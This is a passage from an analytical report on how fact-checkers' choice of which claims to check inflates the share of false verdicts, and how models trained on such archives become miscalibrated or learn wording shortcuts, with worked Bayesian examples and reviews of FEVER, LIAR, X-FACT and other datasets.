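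The 8 percent is approximate. A language model labelled 39 percent of FACTors, and if it did as badly there as on its test cases, about 6 percent of all the ratings in the dataset are wrong, nearly as many as are rated "true". Wack and Warren got 7.6 percent when they counted only original verdicts that always received the same rating. But a verdict that a fact-checker wrote as a one-off sentence passes that test automatically because it was rated only once, so the recount does not rule out errors by the model. FACTors also covers only fact-checks in English, and it omits Reuters, *The Washington Post* and Deutsche Welle because Altuncu and colleagues could not collect their pages.

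### The exception in Wisconsin

Wisconsin Watch, a non-profit newsroom, is the only organisation in FACTors that stands out for confirming claims, finding 73.7 percent of the claims it checked to be true. Wack and Warren attribute this to its practice of answering assigned questions from readers with yes or no.

The newsroom itself describes a smaller role for readers. Wisconsin Watch (2023) says that its "fact briefs" address widely circulating claims, as other fact-checkers' articles do. In its application to join the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN, 2023), which sets standards for the profession, the newsroom says that it decides which statements to check. Readers can suggest claims through a tip line.

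The yes-or-no format may matter more than who asks the question. When Wisconsin Watch checks whether people under 21 may drink in a bar with their parents, "yes" is as useful an answer as "no". It also avoids claims that are partly or sometimes true, which lower the true share at other organisations. Confirming claims helps the newsroom show that it is fair. In its application to the IFCN, it listed briefs that confirmed some attacks on candidates and rejected others on the same candidates as evidence of non-partisanship.

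Wisconsin Watch often confirms claims, even in its political briefs. The most-read brief on a list it published (Wisconsin Watch, 2024) confirmed Ron DeSantis's statement that the national debt had grown by $7.8 trillion during Donald Trump's presidency. Four of the ten briefs on that list answered "yes", as did five of eight recent ones on the website of Gigafact, the non-profit network that developed the format. These lists are short and not random, so they cannot confirm the 73.7 percent figure, but they show that the newsroom regularly publishes true verdicts. Wisconsin Watch produced just over 500 briefs in its first two years, too few to have much effect on the FACTors average.

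### Why the published figures differ

Other published figures for the share of claims that professional fact-checkers rate true range from 29 percent at Snopes to about 0.3 percent in a recent benchmark. The figures differ mostly because researchers define "true" differently and study different sets of claims.

Studies differ on whether to count "Mostly True" claims as true. Lee and colleagues do, which gives a true share of 11 percent for PolitiFact and 29 percent for Snopes. FACTors groups these claims with "Half True" and "Mostly False" under "partially true", so the 8 percent figure leaves them out. When Wack and Warren added them back, the FACTors share rose to 11 percent. Counting the whole "partially true" category as true would overstate the share, because the category includes claims that fact-checkers rated mostly false.

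The definition is the same for Snopes and PolitiFact, so it cannot explain the difference between them. Lee and colleagues suggest that Snopes puts more emphasis on confirming true claims.

The lowest figure comes from *VERITAS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026), a collection of fact-checked claims with any accompanying images and videos. Only about 0.3 percent of the fact-checks produced an "intact" claim, meaning one that is true, leaves out nothing crucial and shows any picture or video in its proper context. A true statement attached to a misleading photograph therefore does not count as intact, and neither does a "Mostly True" claim with an important omission.

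Rothermel and colleagues' filtering may have lowered the figure further. At one stage they discarded 52.8 percent of the fact-checks because they could not retrieve the claim's original source, such as a social media post. This may have removed many remarks from speeches and interviews, which seem to be true more often than viral posts. It is unclear how much the filtering and the strict definition each lowered the figure.

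Starting from a collection of falsehoods has a similar effect. In *Are Fact-Checking Tools Helpful?* (2024), researchers looked up claims from the FakeCovid dataset in Google's search engine for fact-checks. Only one of the 272 relevant verdicts they could analyse was "True".

Grok's 51.4 percent also can't be compared directly with the professional figures, because it leaves out mixed answers, while the FACTors total includes partly true and misleading claims. Including mixed answers in Grok's total lowers its true share to about 41 percent. Claude also counted an answer as "true" if Grok confirmed the post with minor caveats, so the fairer comparison is with the professional "True" and "Mostly True" ratings together, which make up 11 percent.

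| Verdicts counted | What counts as true | True share |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, clear answers only | Confirmed, perhaps with minor caveats | 51.4% |
| Grok, mixed answers included | Confirmed, perhaps with minor caveats | about 41% |
| Snopes | "True" or "Mostly True" | 29% |
| PolitiFact | "True" or "Mostly True" | 11% |
| FACTors, 39 organisations | "True" or "Mostly True" | 11% |
| FACTors, 39 organisations | "True" only | 8% |
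| VERITAS, before balancing | True, in context and with nothing crucial missing | about 0.3% |

The claims still come from different places and years. FACTors covers fact-checks from 1995 to early 2025, while the Grok sample covers two months on one platform. Matching the years more closely would probably widen the gap, because professional fact-checkers rated a smaller share of claims true in recent years.

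The low share of claims that professional fact-checkers rate true more likely comes from a preference for claims that already look wrong, and from leaving investigations unpublished when the claim holds up, than from a preference for viral claims. In the Grok sample, the true share was 54.9 percent among the fifth of posts with the fewest likes and 49.1 percent among the fifth with the most. It also varied little by topic, from 49.4 percent for religion and identity to 58.3 percent for science and climate. A fact-checker who chose at random among popular posts that users had questioned would therefore find a far larger share of them true than professionals do.

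## What selection does to the probability that a claim is false

If fact-checkers are more likely to check false claims than true ones, false claims will be over-represented in their archives even if every verdict is correct. The size of this effect can be calculated with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new information. The effect depends on how common false claims are before selection and on the selection ratio, which is the chance that a false claim gets checked divided by the chance that a true one does. Archives contain only published verdicts, so the ratio also reflects the investigations that fact-checkers abandon.

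### The odds formula

The formula is simplest in terms of odds. The odds that a claim is false are the probability that it is false divided by the probability that it is true, so a probability of 20 percent corresponds to odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. Bayes' rule gives

P(false | checked) = P(checked | false) × P(false) / P(checked)

P(true | checked) = P(checked | true) × P(true) / P(checked)

where the vertical bar means "given that the claim is". Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(checked), the overall chance that a claim gets checked, and leaves

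odds of falsity among checked claims = selection ratio × odds of falsity among all claims.

Suppose 10,000 claims are circulating and 2,000 of them are false. Fact-checkers check 10 percent of the false claims and 1 percent of the true ones, a selection ratio of 10. They publish 200 verdicts of "false" and 80 of "true", so 71 percent of checked claims are false, compared with 20 percent of all claims. The formula gives the same answer, since multiplying the odds of 0.25 among all claims by 10 gives odds of 2.5, or 71 percent. Checking ten times as many claims in the same proportions would leave the 71 percent unchanged.

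If someone trains a model on these verdicts until it is well calibrated on checked claims, the probabilities of falsehood it gives to claims outside the archive will be too high. Well calibrated here means that about 80 percent of the checked claims to which the model gives an 80 percent chance of being false are false. For example, a claim whose topic and wording give it a 30 percent chance of being false has odds of 0.43. The selection ratio raises those odds to 4.3, so the model gives the claim an 81 percent chance of being false.

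| Actual chance that the claim is false | Chance according to a model calibrated on checked claims |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 30% | 81% |
| 50% | 91% |
| 80% | 98% |

With a selection ratio of 10, the model will rate a claim as more likely false than true whenever the claim's chance of being false is greater than one in eleven.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved an equivalent rule for how a probability should change when only the base rate changes. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, derived the odds version for biased data about people. Both results require that the checked false claims resemble false claims in general, and that the checked true claims resemble true claims in general. Selection then multiplies every claim's odds of being false by the same number, which leaves the order of the claims unchanged.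 The model can therefore be good at telling which of two claims is more likely to be false but badly wrong about how likely either is. Favier and colleagues point out that correcting the probabilities amounts to moving the threshold at which the model answers "false".

### When the wording explains the selection

Fact-checkers do not know whether a claim is false when they pick it, so they have to choose claims by what they can observe. Suppose they look only at the wording, and check a random 20 percent of sensational claims and a random 1 percent of plain ones.

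| | Sensational | Plain | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in circulation | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| False claims in circulation | 600 (60%) | 1,400 (15.6%) | 2,000 (20%) |
| Checked claims | 200 | 90 | 290 |
| False claims among those checked | 120 (60%) | 14 (15.6%) | 134 (46%) |

The overall share of false claims still rises, from 20 to 46 percent, but the share within each kind stays the same. A model that receives the original wording can therefore learn the right probability for both kinds, though it has fewer plain examples to learn from. A random sample of 290 claims would have contained about 261 plain ones. This archive has 90, which widens the margin of error on the 15.6 percent figure from about 4 percentage points to about 7.5. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, shows that this kind of error shrinks as the archive grows, provided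 that every kind of claim has some chance of being checked.

The overall selection ratio would be misleading here. Fact-checkers checked 6.7 percent of the false claims and just under 2 percent of the true ones, a ratio of 3.4, but within each kind of claim they checked true and false claims at the same rate, a ratio of exactly 1. Dividing the model's odds that a claim is false by 3.4 to correct for selection would turn a correct 60 percent for sensational claims into an incorrect 30 percent.

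Selection by wording becomes harmful if the dataset leaves the wording out. Fact-checkers often summarise a viral post in neutral language, as Rappler did with the graphic about airborne COVID-19. If the dataset keeps only the summaries, it no longer shows which claims were originally sensational. The model will then learn that each claim has a 46 percent chance of being false, three times the correct figure for plain claims. Leaving out how far a post had spread or which account posted it causes the same problem if those details affected the choice and are related to truth. Zadrozny therefore advises giving the model every variable that influences selection. That is hard with fact-checks because Google's ClaimReview fields do not include the reason for choosing a claim.

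A model can also have the right information but be too simple to use it. Zadrozny trained several types of classifier on census records in which people under 30 were nine times as likely to appear as older people, then tested them on records without this skew. For logistic regression, which models the probability of each label directly, the harm from the skewed sample shrank as the training set grew. For naive Bayes, which assumes that a person's characteristics are unrelated to one another within each class, adding more of the skewed data made the errors worse. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, explains that a model too simple to express the true relationship fits best where the examples are densest. Large language models are flexible enough that the shortage of plain examples is probably a greater risk for them than being too simple.

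### Label shift, covariate shift and the mixed case

The two worked examples illustrate label shift and covariate shift, which are standard categories in machine learning. The first example, with a selection ratio of 10 for every claim, is label shift. The proportions of true and false claims change between training and use, but true claims look the same in both settings, and so do false ones. The second example is covariate shift. The mix of features changes (here, the proportion of sensational claims), but claims with the same features are equally likely to be false in both settings.

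*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) illustrates label shift with pneumonia. A cough is usually weak evidence of pneumonia, but during a January outbreak a much larger share of people who cough have it, even though the disease produces the same symptoms. A model trained in August would therefore underestimate pneumonia in January. A model trained on fact-checks and then used to judge everyday claims would make the reverse mistake and overestimate how often they are false, just as a model trained during the outbreak would overestimate pneumonia in August.

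Real fact-checking almost certainly selects claims on both their features and their truth. Choosing claims for their topic or reach is selection on features, though a model that receives only the claim's text may not have access to those features. Dropping an investigation because the claim held up is selection on truth. If fact-checkers do this more in some areas than in others, the selection ratio will vary with the topic. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) calls this "conditional probability shift", meaning that the chance of each label changes by an amount that depends on some feature, while everything else about the examples stays the same. Its example is a disease whose frequency changes by different amounts at different ages.

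In the mixed case, the model's ranking of claims can be wrong too. A health claim and a sports claim might each have a 30 percent chance of being false. If the selection ratio is 10 for health and 2 for sports, a model calibrated on checked claims will give the health claim an 81 percent chance of being false and the sports claim 46 percent. This gap comes entirely from how fact-checkers select claims, not from any difference in reliability, and no single threshold would correct it.

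### Why nobody can read the ratio off the archive

Only checked claims have verdicts, so very different situations can produce the same archive, as with PolitiFact's record on the two parties. We would expect an archive with 200 false claims and 80 true ones if 20 percent of all claims were false and the selection ratio were 10, if half were false and the ratio were 2.5, or if 71 percent were false and fact-checkers chose at random. With no assumptions about the other 9,720 claims, the total number of false claims in circulation could be anything from 200 to 9,920.

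This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which someone's earlier decision determines which cases have a known outcome. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, uses the example of bail, where a judge must release a defendant for the court to learn whether that defendant would fail to appear. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists many other fields with the problem, including lending, medical testing and social media moderation.

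De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain that a model trained only on cases people selected estimates a different probability from the one its users want. A model trained on fact-checks estimates how likely a claim is to be false given that a fact-checker chose it, but users want to know how likely it is to be false whether or not it was chosen. The model also has to extrapolate to claims that fact-checkers never choose, such as dull, accurate sentences, because it has no examples of them.

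De-Arteaga and colleagues studied this problem using 83,311 referrals to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide which calls to investigate, and the data include whether a child was later placed outside the home only for those calls. In a version with partly simulated outcomes, workers were right to dismiss every call that did not look clearly serious. A model trained only on investigated calls did badly on the calls workers had confidently dismissed, but the researchers could see this only when they included those calls in the test. With the county's real outcomes, though, the model gave relatively low risk scores to confidently dismissed calls. A model can therefore extrapolate sensibly to cases nobody selected, but testing it only on selected cases will not show whether it does.

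Selection can therefore distort a model's test scores as much as its training. In the first worked example, a program that answered "false" to everything would be right on 71 percent of checked claims but 20 percent of all claims. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) recounts that medical researchers have studied a similar problem, called verification bias, since at least the 1980s. If only patients who already look ill receive the definitive test for a disease, estimates of a cheaper test's accuracy can be wrong.

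More sophisticated statistics can help only if their assumptions hold. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can give only a range of possible values for some measures of performance when decision-makers act on information that the model lacks. It obtains exact values by assuming that selection depends only on recorded features and that every kind of case has some chance of selection. Fact-checks probably violate both assumptions, because fact-checkers can look at the account, the image and some preliminary research when choosing claims, and they ignore many kinds of claim altogether. To estimate the selection ratio, researchers need information about claims that fact-checkers did not choose.

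### Rough estimates from X

Grok's answers provide some of that information, because Grok judged posts whether or not anyone had written a Community Note on them. If its verdicts are treated as correct, the selection ratio for notes is about 2.5, based on the flagging rates given earlier of 25.4 percent for posts judged false and 10 percent for posts judged true. The ratio is more than 4 for displayed notes, which Wack and Warren found on 7 percent of posts judged false and 1.6 percent of posts judged true. If Grok's mistakes are unrelated to which posts attract notes, the real ratios are larger, because misjudged posts make the two groups look more alike.

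The ratio for displayed notes also seems to vary by topic, as it would in the mixed case. It is about 6 for war and geopolitics (6.8 against 1.1 percent) but about 2.6 for technology and AI (10 against 3.8 percent). Many of these figures depend on few posts. The ratio of 13 for entertainment, for example, must depend on a single true post with a displayed note.

There is no comparable set of posts for professional fact-checkers, but we can calculate a ratio from the shares rated true, which are 8 percent in FACTors and 51.4 percent in Grok's answers. The odds of falsity are 92 / 8, or 11.5, among the professionals' claims and 48.6 / 51.4, or 0.95, among the posts that Grok judged. The odds are therefore about 12 times as high among the professionals' claims.

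That number is only an illustration, because the two true shares are not directly comparable. The ratio falls to between 5 and 6 with the closer match from the earlier comparison (11 and about 41 percent), and rises to about 95 with the median true share among the larger organisations (1.1 percent). All these figures compare fact-checkers' choices with posts that X users had already questioned, not with everything people say. If users question false posts more often than true ones, the ratio relative to all claims is higher still.

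### When being checked is good evidence

It is sometimes sound to infer that a claim is probably false because it is being checked. In the first worked example, a claim picked at random has a 20 percent chance of being false. Someone who then learns that a fact-checker has published a verdict on it, but not what the verdict was, should raise that estimate to 71 percent. Learning this multiplies the odds that the claim is false by the selection ratio.

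The inference goes wrong if the claim reached the model by a different route. For example, a newspaper might run every sentence of its own articles through an AI checker before publication. The selection ratio is then 1, and being checked is not evidence that a sentence is true or false. A question from an X user is also weaker evidence of falsity than a professional fact-check, and professionals differ too. Wisconsin Watch confirms most of the claims it checks, so a reader who sees only the question in one of its headlines has no reason to expect the answer "no". If fact-checkers abandon investigations mainly when claims hold up, a claim still under investigation is also less likely to be false than one with a published verdict.

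Counting selection twice is also an error. The estimates of a model trained on an archive with a selection ratio of 10 already include that factor. If the model then treats a dispute in its search results as new evidence and multiplies the odds by 10 again, the two multiplications together raise a 30 percent chance that a claim is false to 98 percent.

Even a correct inference from selection gives only a starting probability, which other evidence can change. Suppose a checked claim from the first example starts with odds of falsity of 2.5 to 1, and an investigator finds a document that is 100 times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds of falsity fall to 0.025 to 1, a probability of about 2 percent. A model that follows the "contested means false" rule would still answer "false" because it ignores the document.

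### How the costs of mistakes set the threshold

A probability does not settle what a system should do with a claim. That also depends on how bad it is to call a true claim false compared with calling a false claim true. If correct answers cost nothing, Elkan's rule is to answer "false" when the probability of falsity is at least

cost of calling a true claim false / (cost of calling a true claim false + cost of calling a false claim true).

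If rejecting a true claim is as bad as accepting a false one, the threshold for rejecting a claim is a 50 percent probability that it is false. If rejecting a true claim is four times as bad, for instance because the claim is a health warning, the threshold rises to 80 percent. If accepting a false claim is four times as bad, it drops to 20 percent. Elkan notes that a bank can reasonably refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one would cost much more than refusing a legitimate one.

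The same reasoning can justify investigating a claim that is probably true. A claim with a 30 percent chance of being false can be worth a few hours of a fact-checker's time, because the check might catch a harmful falsehood. That chance is too low to justify publicly labeling the claim "false", since a wrong label does much more harm than an unnecessary check. But a model calibrated on checked claims, with a selection ratio of 10, would estimate an 81 percent chance that the claim is false. It would label the claim false even with the threshold set at 80 percent specifically to protect true claims.

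## What classifiers trained on fact-checks learn from the wording of claims

A model could learn the "contested means false" rule from the text of claims alone. To test how well the text predicts the verdict, researchers train a claim-only classifier, which sees no evidence. They compare its score with a majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common verdict. If the classifier scores much higher, something about the claims' wording or topic predicts their verdicts.

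A classifier that sees only the claim can predict verdicts well for several reasons, and its accuracy does not show which ones apply. It may be using an annotation artefact, which arises when people write false claims for a dataset in a recognisable way. It may also be using a selection artefact, which arises when the false claims that fact-checkers choose differ in wording or topic from the true claims they choose. Annotation artefacts can show that models exploit wording, but only selection artefacts come from fact-checkers' choices. The classifier may also do well because it has learned the relevant facts, or because some wording really is more common in falsehoods.

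### Giveaway phrases in FEVER

The best-known claim-only result comes from FEVER, a dataset of 185,445 claims that annotators wrote by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Each claim's label records whether evidence from Wikipedia supports it, refutes it or is not enough to decide. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, an early language model from Google, on the claims alone. It chose the right label 61.7 percent of the time, while always choosing the most common label would have been right 33.3 percent of the time. The leading system that used the evidence scored only about eight percentage points higher than BERT.

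To find out why, they scored each phrase *w* for how strongly it pointed to a label *l*:

*p*(*w*, *l*) × log( *p*(*l* | *w*) / *p*(*l*) ).

The first factor gives more weight to common phrases, and the second to phrases that appear with the label more often than the label's overall frequency would predict. Most of the top phrases for "refuted" were negations. In the training data, 83 percent of the uses of "did not" were in refuted claims, as were 90 percent of those of "yet to" and 88 percent of those of "failed to". All three phrases were even more reliable clues in the test data.

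Classifiers can learn to associate a claim's wording with its verdict because of how annotators write false claims, a pattern known as an annotation artefact. An annotator who has to turn a true sentence into a false one can negate it, as in FEVER's refuted claim "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers." Factual knowledge seems to matter less. When Schuster and colleagues trained an older type of classifier with random numbers in place of word representations learned from other text, its accuracy fell only from 57.3 to 54.1 percent.

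### The symmetric test set

A high claim-only score does not prove that a model with access to the evidence ignores it. Schuster and colleagues therefore built a test in which the claim alone is useless. For each original claim and its evidence, they wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence that state the opposite facts. Combining them gives four pairs:

| Claim | Evidence: "He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons." | Evidence: "He played for the Giants and no other team." |
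|---|---|---|
| "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers." | Refuted (original pair) | Supported |
| "Magic Johnson played for the Lakers." | Supported | Refuted |

Every claim appears once with each label, so a classifier that sees only the claim can't exceed 50 percent accuracy. The full set has 956 pairs, built from 239 original pairs. Two people labelled a sample of 285 pairs and agreed with the intended labels 94 percent of the time, so the pairs are not especially hard for humans.

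BERT, this time trained with evidence, fell from 86.2 percent on ordinary FEVER pairs to 58.3 percent on the new ones, and the leading system fell from 81.8 to 58.7 percent. Giveaway phrases may not explain the whole drop, because much of the new evidence is fictional. A model that had learned about Magic Johnson's career from Wikipedia might rely on that instead of a sentence about the Giants.

The size of the drop also varies between studies. Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, used a larger release of the symmetric data and trained their own models. Their BERT model's accuracy fell from 86.9 to 74.8 percent, and that of RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, fell from 88.1 to 78.3 percent. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) kept FEVER claims fixed while swapping the evidence. A model given the claim reached about 84 percent accuracy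 on the ordinary task but tended to keep its original answer after the swap.

These results are good evidence that models use a claim's wording when that is easier than using the evidence. We can't infer much about fact-checking from them, because nobody chose FEVER's claims for being disputed. Rewriting claims also doesn't always leave such obvious clues in the wording. Rothermel and colleagues added true claims to VERITAS by correcting false ones, and found no strong evidence that models could exploit the style of the corrected claims.

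### Claims from real fact-checks

The claims in LIAR and MultiFC come from fact-checkers, so annotators didn't have to invent false ones. LIAR contains 12,836 claims from PolitiFact, and MultiFC contains about 35,000 from 26 fact-checking websites. Thorne and Vlachos trained RoBERTa on each dataset, with and without the text that accompanies each claim.

| Dataset | Claim only | Claim and second text |
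|---|---|---|
| LIAR-Plus (an extended LIAR), all ratings | 28.7% | 20.5% |
| LIAR-Plus, true or false only | 72.6% | 70.5% |
| MultiFC | 46.0% | 44.8% |
| FEVER, three labels | 61.5% | 88.9% |
| FEVER, supported or refuted only | 79.1% | 92.2% |

The second text made the model slightly or considerably worse on the fact-checkers' claims. Thorne and Vlachos point out that this text is not real evidence in LIAR-Plus or MultiFC, so the model had less reason to use it than in FEVER. They attribute the cues in these two datasets to political viewpoints rather than annotators' habits, but did not test this explanation. They also don't report how accurate a model would be if it always guessed the most common label. An accuracy of 72.6 percent would be unimpressive if 70 percent of the claims had the same label.

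*X-FACT* (Gupta and Srikumar, 2021) contains 31,189 fact-checked claims in 25 languages, with seven possible ratings. A model given only the claim had a macro F1 of 38.2, compared with 6.9 for a baseline that always answers "false". Macro F1 scores a model on each rating separately, penalising both missed claims and wrong guesses, and then averages the scores. The gap looks larger than it would in accuracy, because the baseline scores zero on the other six ratings.

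Next, they gave a model five snippets of Google search results for each claim. It scored 38.9, barely better than the claim-only model. When they replaced the snippets with random ones in the same language, the score was still 37.5, so most of the performance came from the claims themselves. Poor evidence may partly explain this. Of 100 Hindi claims they examined by hand, only 45 had snippets with enough information for a verdict, while the full web pages would have been enough for 83.

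The cues also worked poorly on unfamiliar websites and languages. On claims in the same languages from fact-checkers absent from the training data, the claim-only score fell to 16.2, against a baseline of 10.6. In new languages it was 14.7, against a baseline of 7.6. The model had mostly learned patterns specific to individual websites or languages. Fact-checkers differ in their topics, style and how often they use each rating, so a model that recognised the website could guess its usual verdict, much as the pneumonia network could recognise a hospital.

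X-FACT may understate this problem. Gupta and Srikumar removed 54 websites because more than 80 percent of the claims on each had the same label. Removing them makes the dataset better for training but leaves out the sites where selection probably had the strongest effect.

The results on LIAR, MultiFC and X-FACT are all consistent with selection artefacts, but none of the experiments isolates them. When fact-checkers summarise claims, they may word the ones they consider false differently from the ones they consider true. That difference in wording would be closer to an annotation artefact, even though the claims came from the real world.

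### Celebrity names in FakeNewsNet

A study of news articles comes closer to identifying selection as the cause. In *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) examined FakeNewsNet, whose articles and labels come from fact-checking websites, including PolitiFact and the celebrity gossip site GossipCop. Their simple model, which counted the words in each headline and ignored their order, was right about 78 percent of the time. A BERT model given the whole article as well as the headline reached only 81 percent.

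In the simple model, the words that most strongly predicted an unreliable article included "trump", "brad", "pitt" and "jenner", and those that most strongly predicted a reliable one included "season", "awards" and "the". After looking through the articles, Zhou and colleagues attributed this pattern to what fact-checking websites select. Most of the unreliable articles had clickbait headlines about celebrities, while the reliable ones had calmer headlines and more varied subjects.

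This explanation is plausible, since a site that investigates celebrity rumours will collect many false stories about celebrities. But Zhou and colleagues did not compare the articles with others that nobody had selected for checking. The same pattern could arise if the dataset's builders took true and false articles from different kinds of outlet. Some labels are also doubtful. One article marked unreliable reported celebrities' reactions to a terrorist attack in New York and included the tweets it described. The builders had used Google to find the original articles, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that the search sometimes returned the wrong one.

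### When the label belongs to the publisher

Some datasets label articles by who published them, which gives models another shortcut. In the NELA dataset, every article takes the reliability rating of its news outlet. Zhou and colleagues found that RoBERTa classified 96.9 percent of articles correctly when the same outlets appeared in training and testing, but only 80.4 percent when the test outlets were new. When they gave each outlet a random label, the model still reached 95 percent accuracy on other articles from the same outlets, which was possible only if it had learned to recognise the outlets.

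*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) audits an extreme case, ISOT, a popular collection of 21,417 real articles from Reuters and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checking organisations had flagged. The two groups share no subject labels, so a classifier given only the subject field scored a perfect F1 of 1.000. The word "Reuters" appears in 99.2 percent of the real articles and almost none of the fake ones.

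After Verma deleted the subject field, the mentions of Reuters and the duplicate articles, a simple word-based model still scored 0.981. Deleting the 1,000 most useful single words lowered the score only to 0.926. The remaining signal was spread across the publishers' general style, so deleting a short list of words could not remove it.

Verma then tested three models trained on ISOT on the claims in LIAR. Given one false and one true claim, the models ranked the false one as more likely to be fake only 54 to 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. None beat the baseline of always predicting the most common label. Moving from long articles to short political claims would be difficult for any model, but a near-perfect detector of falsehood should have done better than this.

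Fact-checkers flagged the outlets, but their choices had little to do with the ISOT result. The shortcut arose because the dataset's builders took all the real articles from one news agency. A claim-only score can therefore reflect a third cause, the identity of the source, which researchers need to rule out before attributing the score to selection.

### What broader audits can detect

*A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* checked many datasets for simple cues. The researchers trained a classifier to predict "true" or "false" using only the 40 most frequent words in each dataset, leaving out very common function words. They flagged six datasets of claims: CoAID, IFND, MM-COVID, TruthSeeker2023, Twitter15 and Twitter16. In TruthSeeker2023, nearly all tweets that mention politicians are labelled false, and the labels vary more only for tweets that mention Trump. Tweets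 containing "vaccines" or "pfizer" are consistently labelled false, while those containing "marijuana" or "wealth" are always labelled true.

A dataset can pass this check and still contain wording cues. FEVER, LIAR and X-FACT all passed, even though claim-only classifiers do well on FEVER and X-FACT. The check covers only a few frequent words, and lists of function words usually include "did" and "not", which together are FEVER's most obvious wording cue.

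For the same audit, eight human experts and an AI model examined samples from 29 datasets, and all nine concluded that at least half of the claims cannot be properly assessed without a search. For example, "The senator said the earth is flat" does not identify the senator. A claim-only classifier that predicts the labels of such claims has probably learned a shortcut.

In *Truth over Tricks* (2025), Wan, Wu and colleagues tested how easily models learn such shortcuts. They rearranged existing data so that a cue such as negative sentiment went with falsehood in training and with truth in the test. On Pheme, a collection of rumours from Twitter, the accuracy of the language model DeBERTa fell from 89.7 percent with ordinary training data to 31 percent with the rearranged data. But on GossipCop, it rose from 47.6 to 57.1 percent. Some of the tests seem to have been tiny, since the GossipCop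 figures match 10 and 12 correct answers out of 21.

These experiments show that models will learn a misleading cue if the training data contain one, but not that the original data contained one. In Pheme, true and false items had similar distributions of sentiment, style and topic before Wan and colleagues rearranged the data.

### Simple text models on climate claims

Claim-only classifiers can still compare well with recent fact-checking systems. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models on four datasets. One was ClimateCheck, which pairs informal social media claims about the climate with 394,269 scientific abstracts. The systems had to decide whether the science supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient to judge it.

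| Model | Uses evidence? | Accuracy on ClimateCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Longformer, a language model trained on the claims | No | 61.8% |
| Logistic regression on weighted word counts | No | 60.2% |
| AIC CTU, winner of the 2025 AVeriTeC competition | Yes | 39.7% |
| SANCTUARY, the runner-up | Yes | 37.0% |
| Random guessing | No | 34.9% |

Bad retrieval partly explains this. Slang and hashtags share few words with scientific abstracts, and the two competition systems found only about a tenth of the relevant abstracts in their first five results. A system given irrelevant evidence can do worse than one given none. The comparison also favours the simple models because they were trained on ClimateCheck's own labels, while the competition systems came from another setting.

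Some claims may also be repeated in the data. Usmanova and colleagues count 7,675 claims in ClimateFEVER, another of the four datasets. That is exactly five times the 1,535 claims that other researchers report, and each of those claims has five pieces of evidence. If the rows are really pairs of claims and evidence, the same claim could appear in both training and testing, and a claim-only classifier could memorise its label. Usmanova and colleagues report removing duplicate claims, which is hard to reconcile with that count. ClimateCheck should also be checked for repeated claims before anyone attributes its result entirely to wording.

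A model can also score well from the claim alone because it knows the subject. Usmanova and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, 55 ClimateCheck claims without training it on the dataset. It judged 69.1 percent correctly from the claim alone, 60 percent with retrieved evidence and 70.9 percent with evidence that human annotators chose. The first and last figures differ by one claim. The model probably knows a good deal of climate science, although it may also have seen published fact-checks of similar claims.

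ClimateCheck is weak evidence about how fact-checkers select claims, because only 12 percent of its labels are "refutes". AVeriTeC is more relevant because its claims come from fact-checkers. Nearly 60 percent of its training labels are "refuted", and models that saw only the claims were right 55 to 58 percent of the time, so always answering "refuted" would probably have done about as well. These models still learned something from the claims, since one of them, Longformer, had a macro F1 of 37.8, compared with 23.3 for random guessing. SANCTUARY, which used evidence, reached 70.9 percent accuracy on AVeriTeC.

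### Claims from search questions

Claim-only classifiers do much worse on a dataset whose claims come from questions people typed into a search engine, rather than being invented as falsehoods or chosen for fact-checking. *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* (Thorne, Glockner and colleagues, 2021) describes the dataset, an early version of AmbiFC with about 10,900 claims. Annotators rewrote the yes-or-no questions as statements, keeping as much of the wording as possible. "Is sweet Italian sausage the same as mild?" became "Sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild." Other annotators then judged whether sections of Wikipedia supported each claim, refuted it or did neither.

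A BERT classifier that saw only the claims was right 62.2 percent of the time, compared with a baseline of 60.5 percent for always guessing the most common label. When Thorne and colleagues left out the neutral sections, the classifier scored 71.7 percent against a baseline of 68.6 percent. On FEVER, Schuster and colleagues' claim-only BERT beat its baseline by more than 28 points.

Some of this difference comes from how the labels work. In AmbiFC, each label applies to a claim paired with one section of a Wikipedia article, and claims have between five and six sections on average. A claim-only classifier has to give the same answer for all of a claim's sections, even when their labels differ. About 15 percent of the claims have both supporting and refuting sections. For example, a section about Britain would support the claim that the legal drinking age is 18, and one about the United States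 would refute it. Even a claim-only classifier that knew all the facts would therefore make many mistakes. The comparison without neutral sections reduces this problem but does not remove it.

AmbiFC shows that the labels in a dataset of real claims are not always predictable from the claims' wording, but it differs from LIAR and X-FACT in too many ways to show how much of the claim-only performance on those datasets comes from fact-checkers' selection. Its claims are more about laws, films and food than political disputes, and supporting sections outnumber refuting ones by about two to one. A better test would compare claims that fact-checkers chose with a random sample from the same places and on the same topics, and have one team label both.

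### When wording is fair evidence

A claim's wording can be fair evidence of whether it is true, as in the earlier example, where sensational claims were false more often than plain ones. But the choice of which claims to fact-check can make even a real clue like this look stronger than it is.

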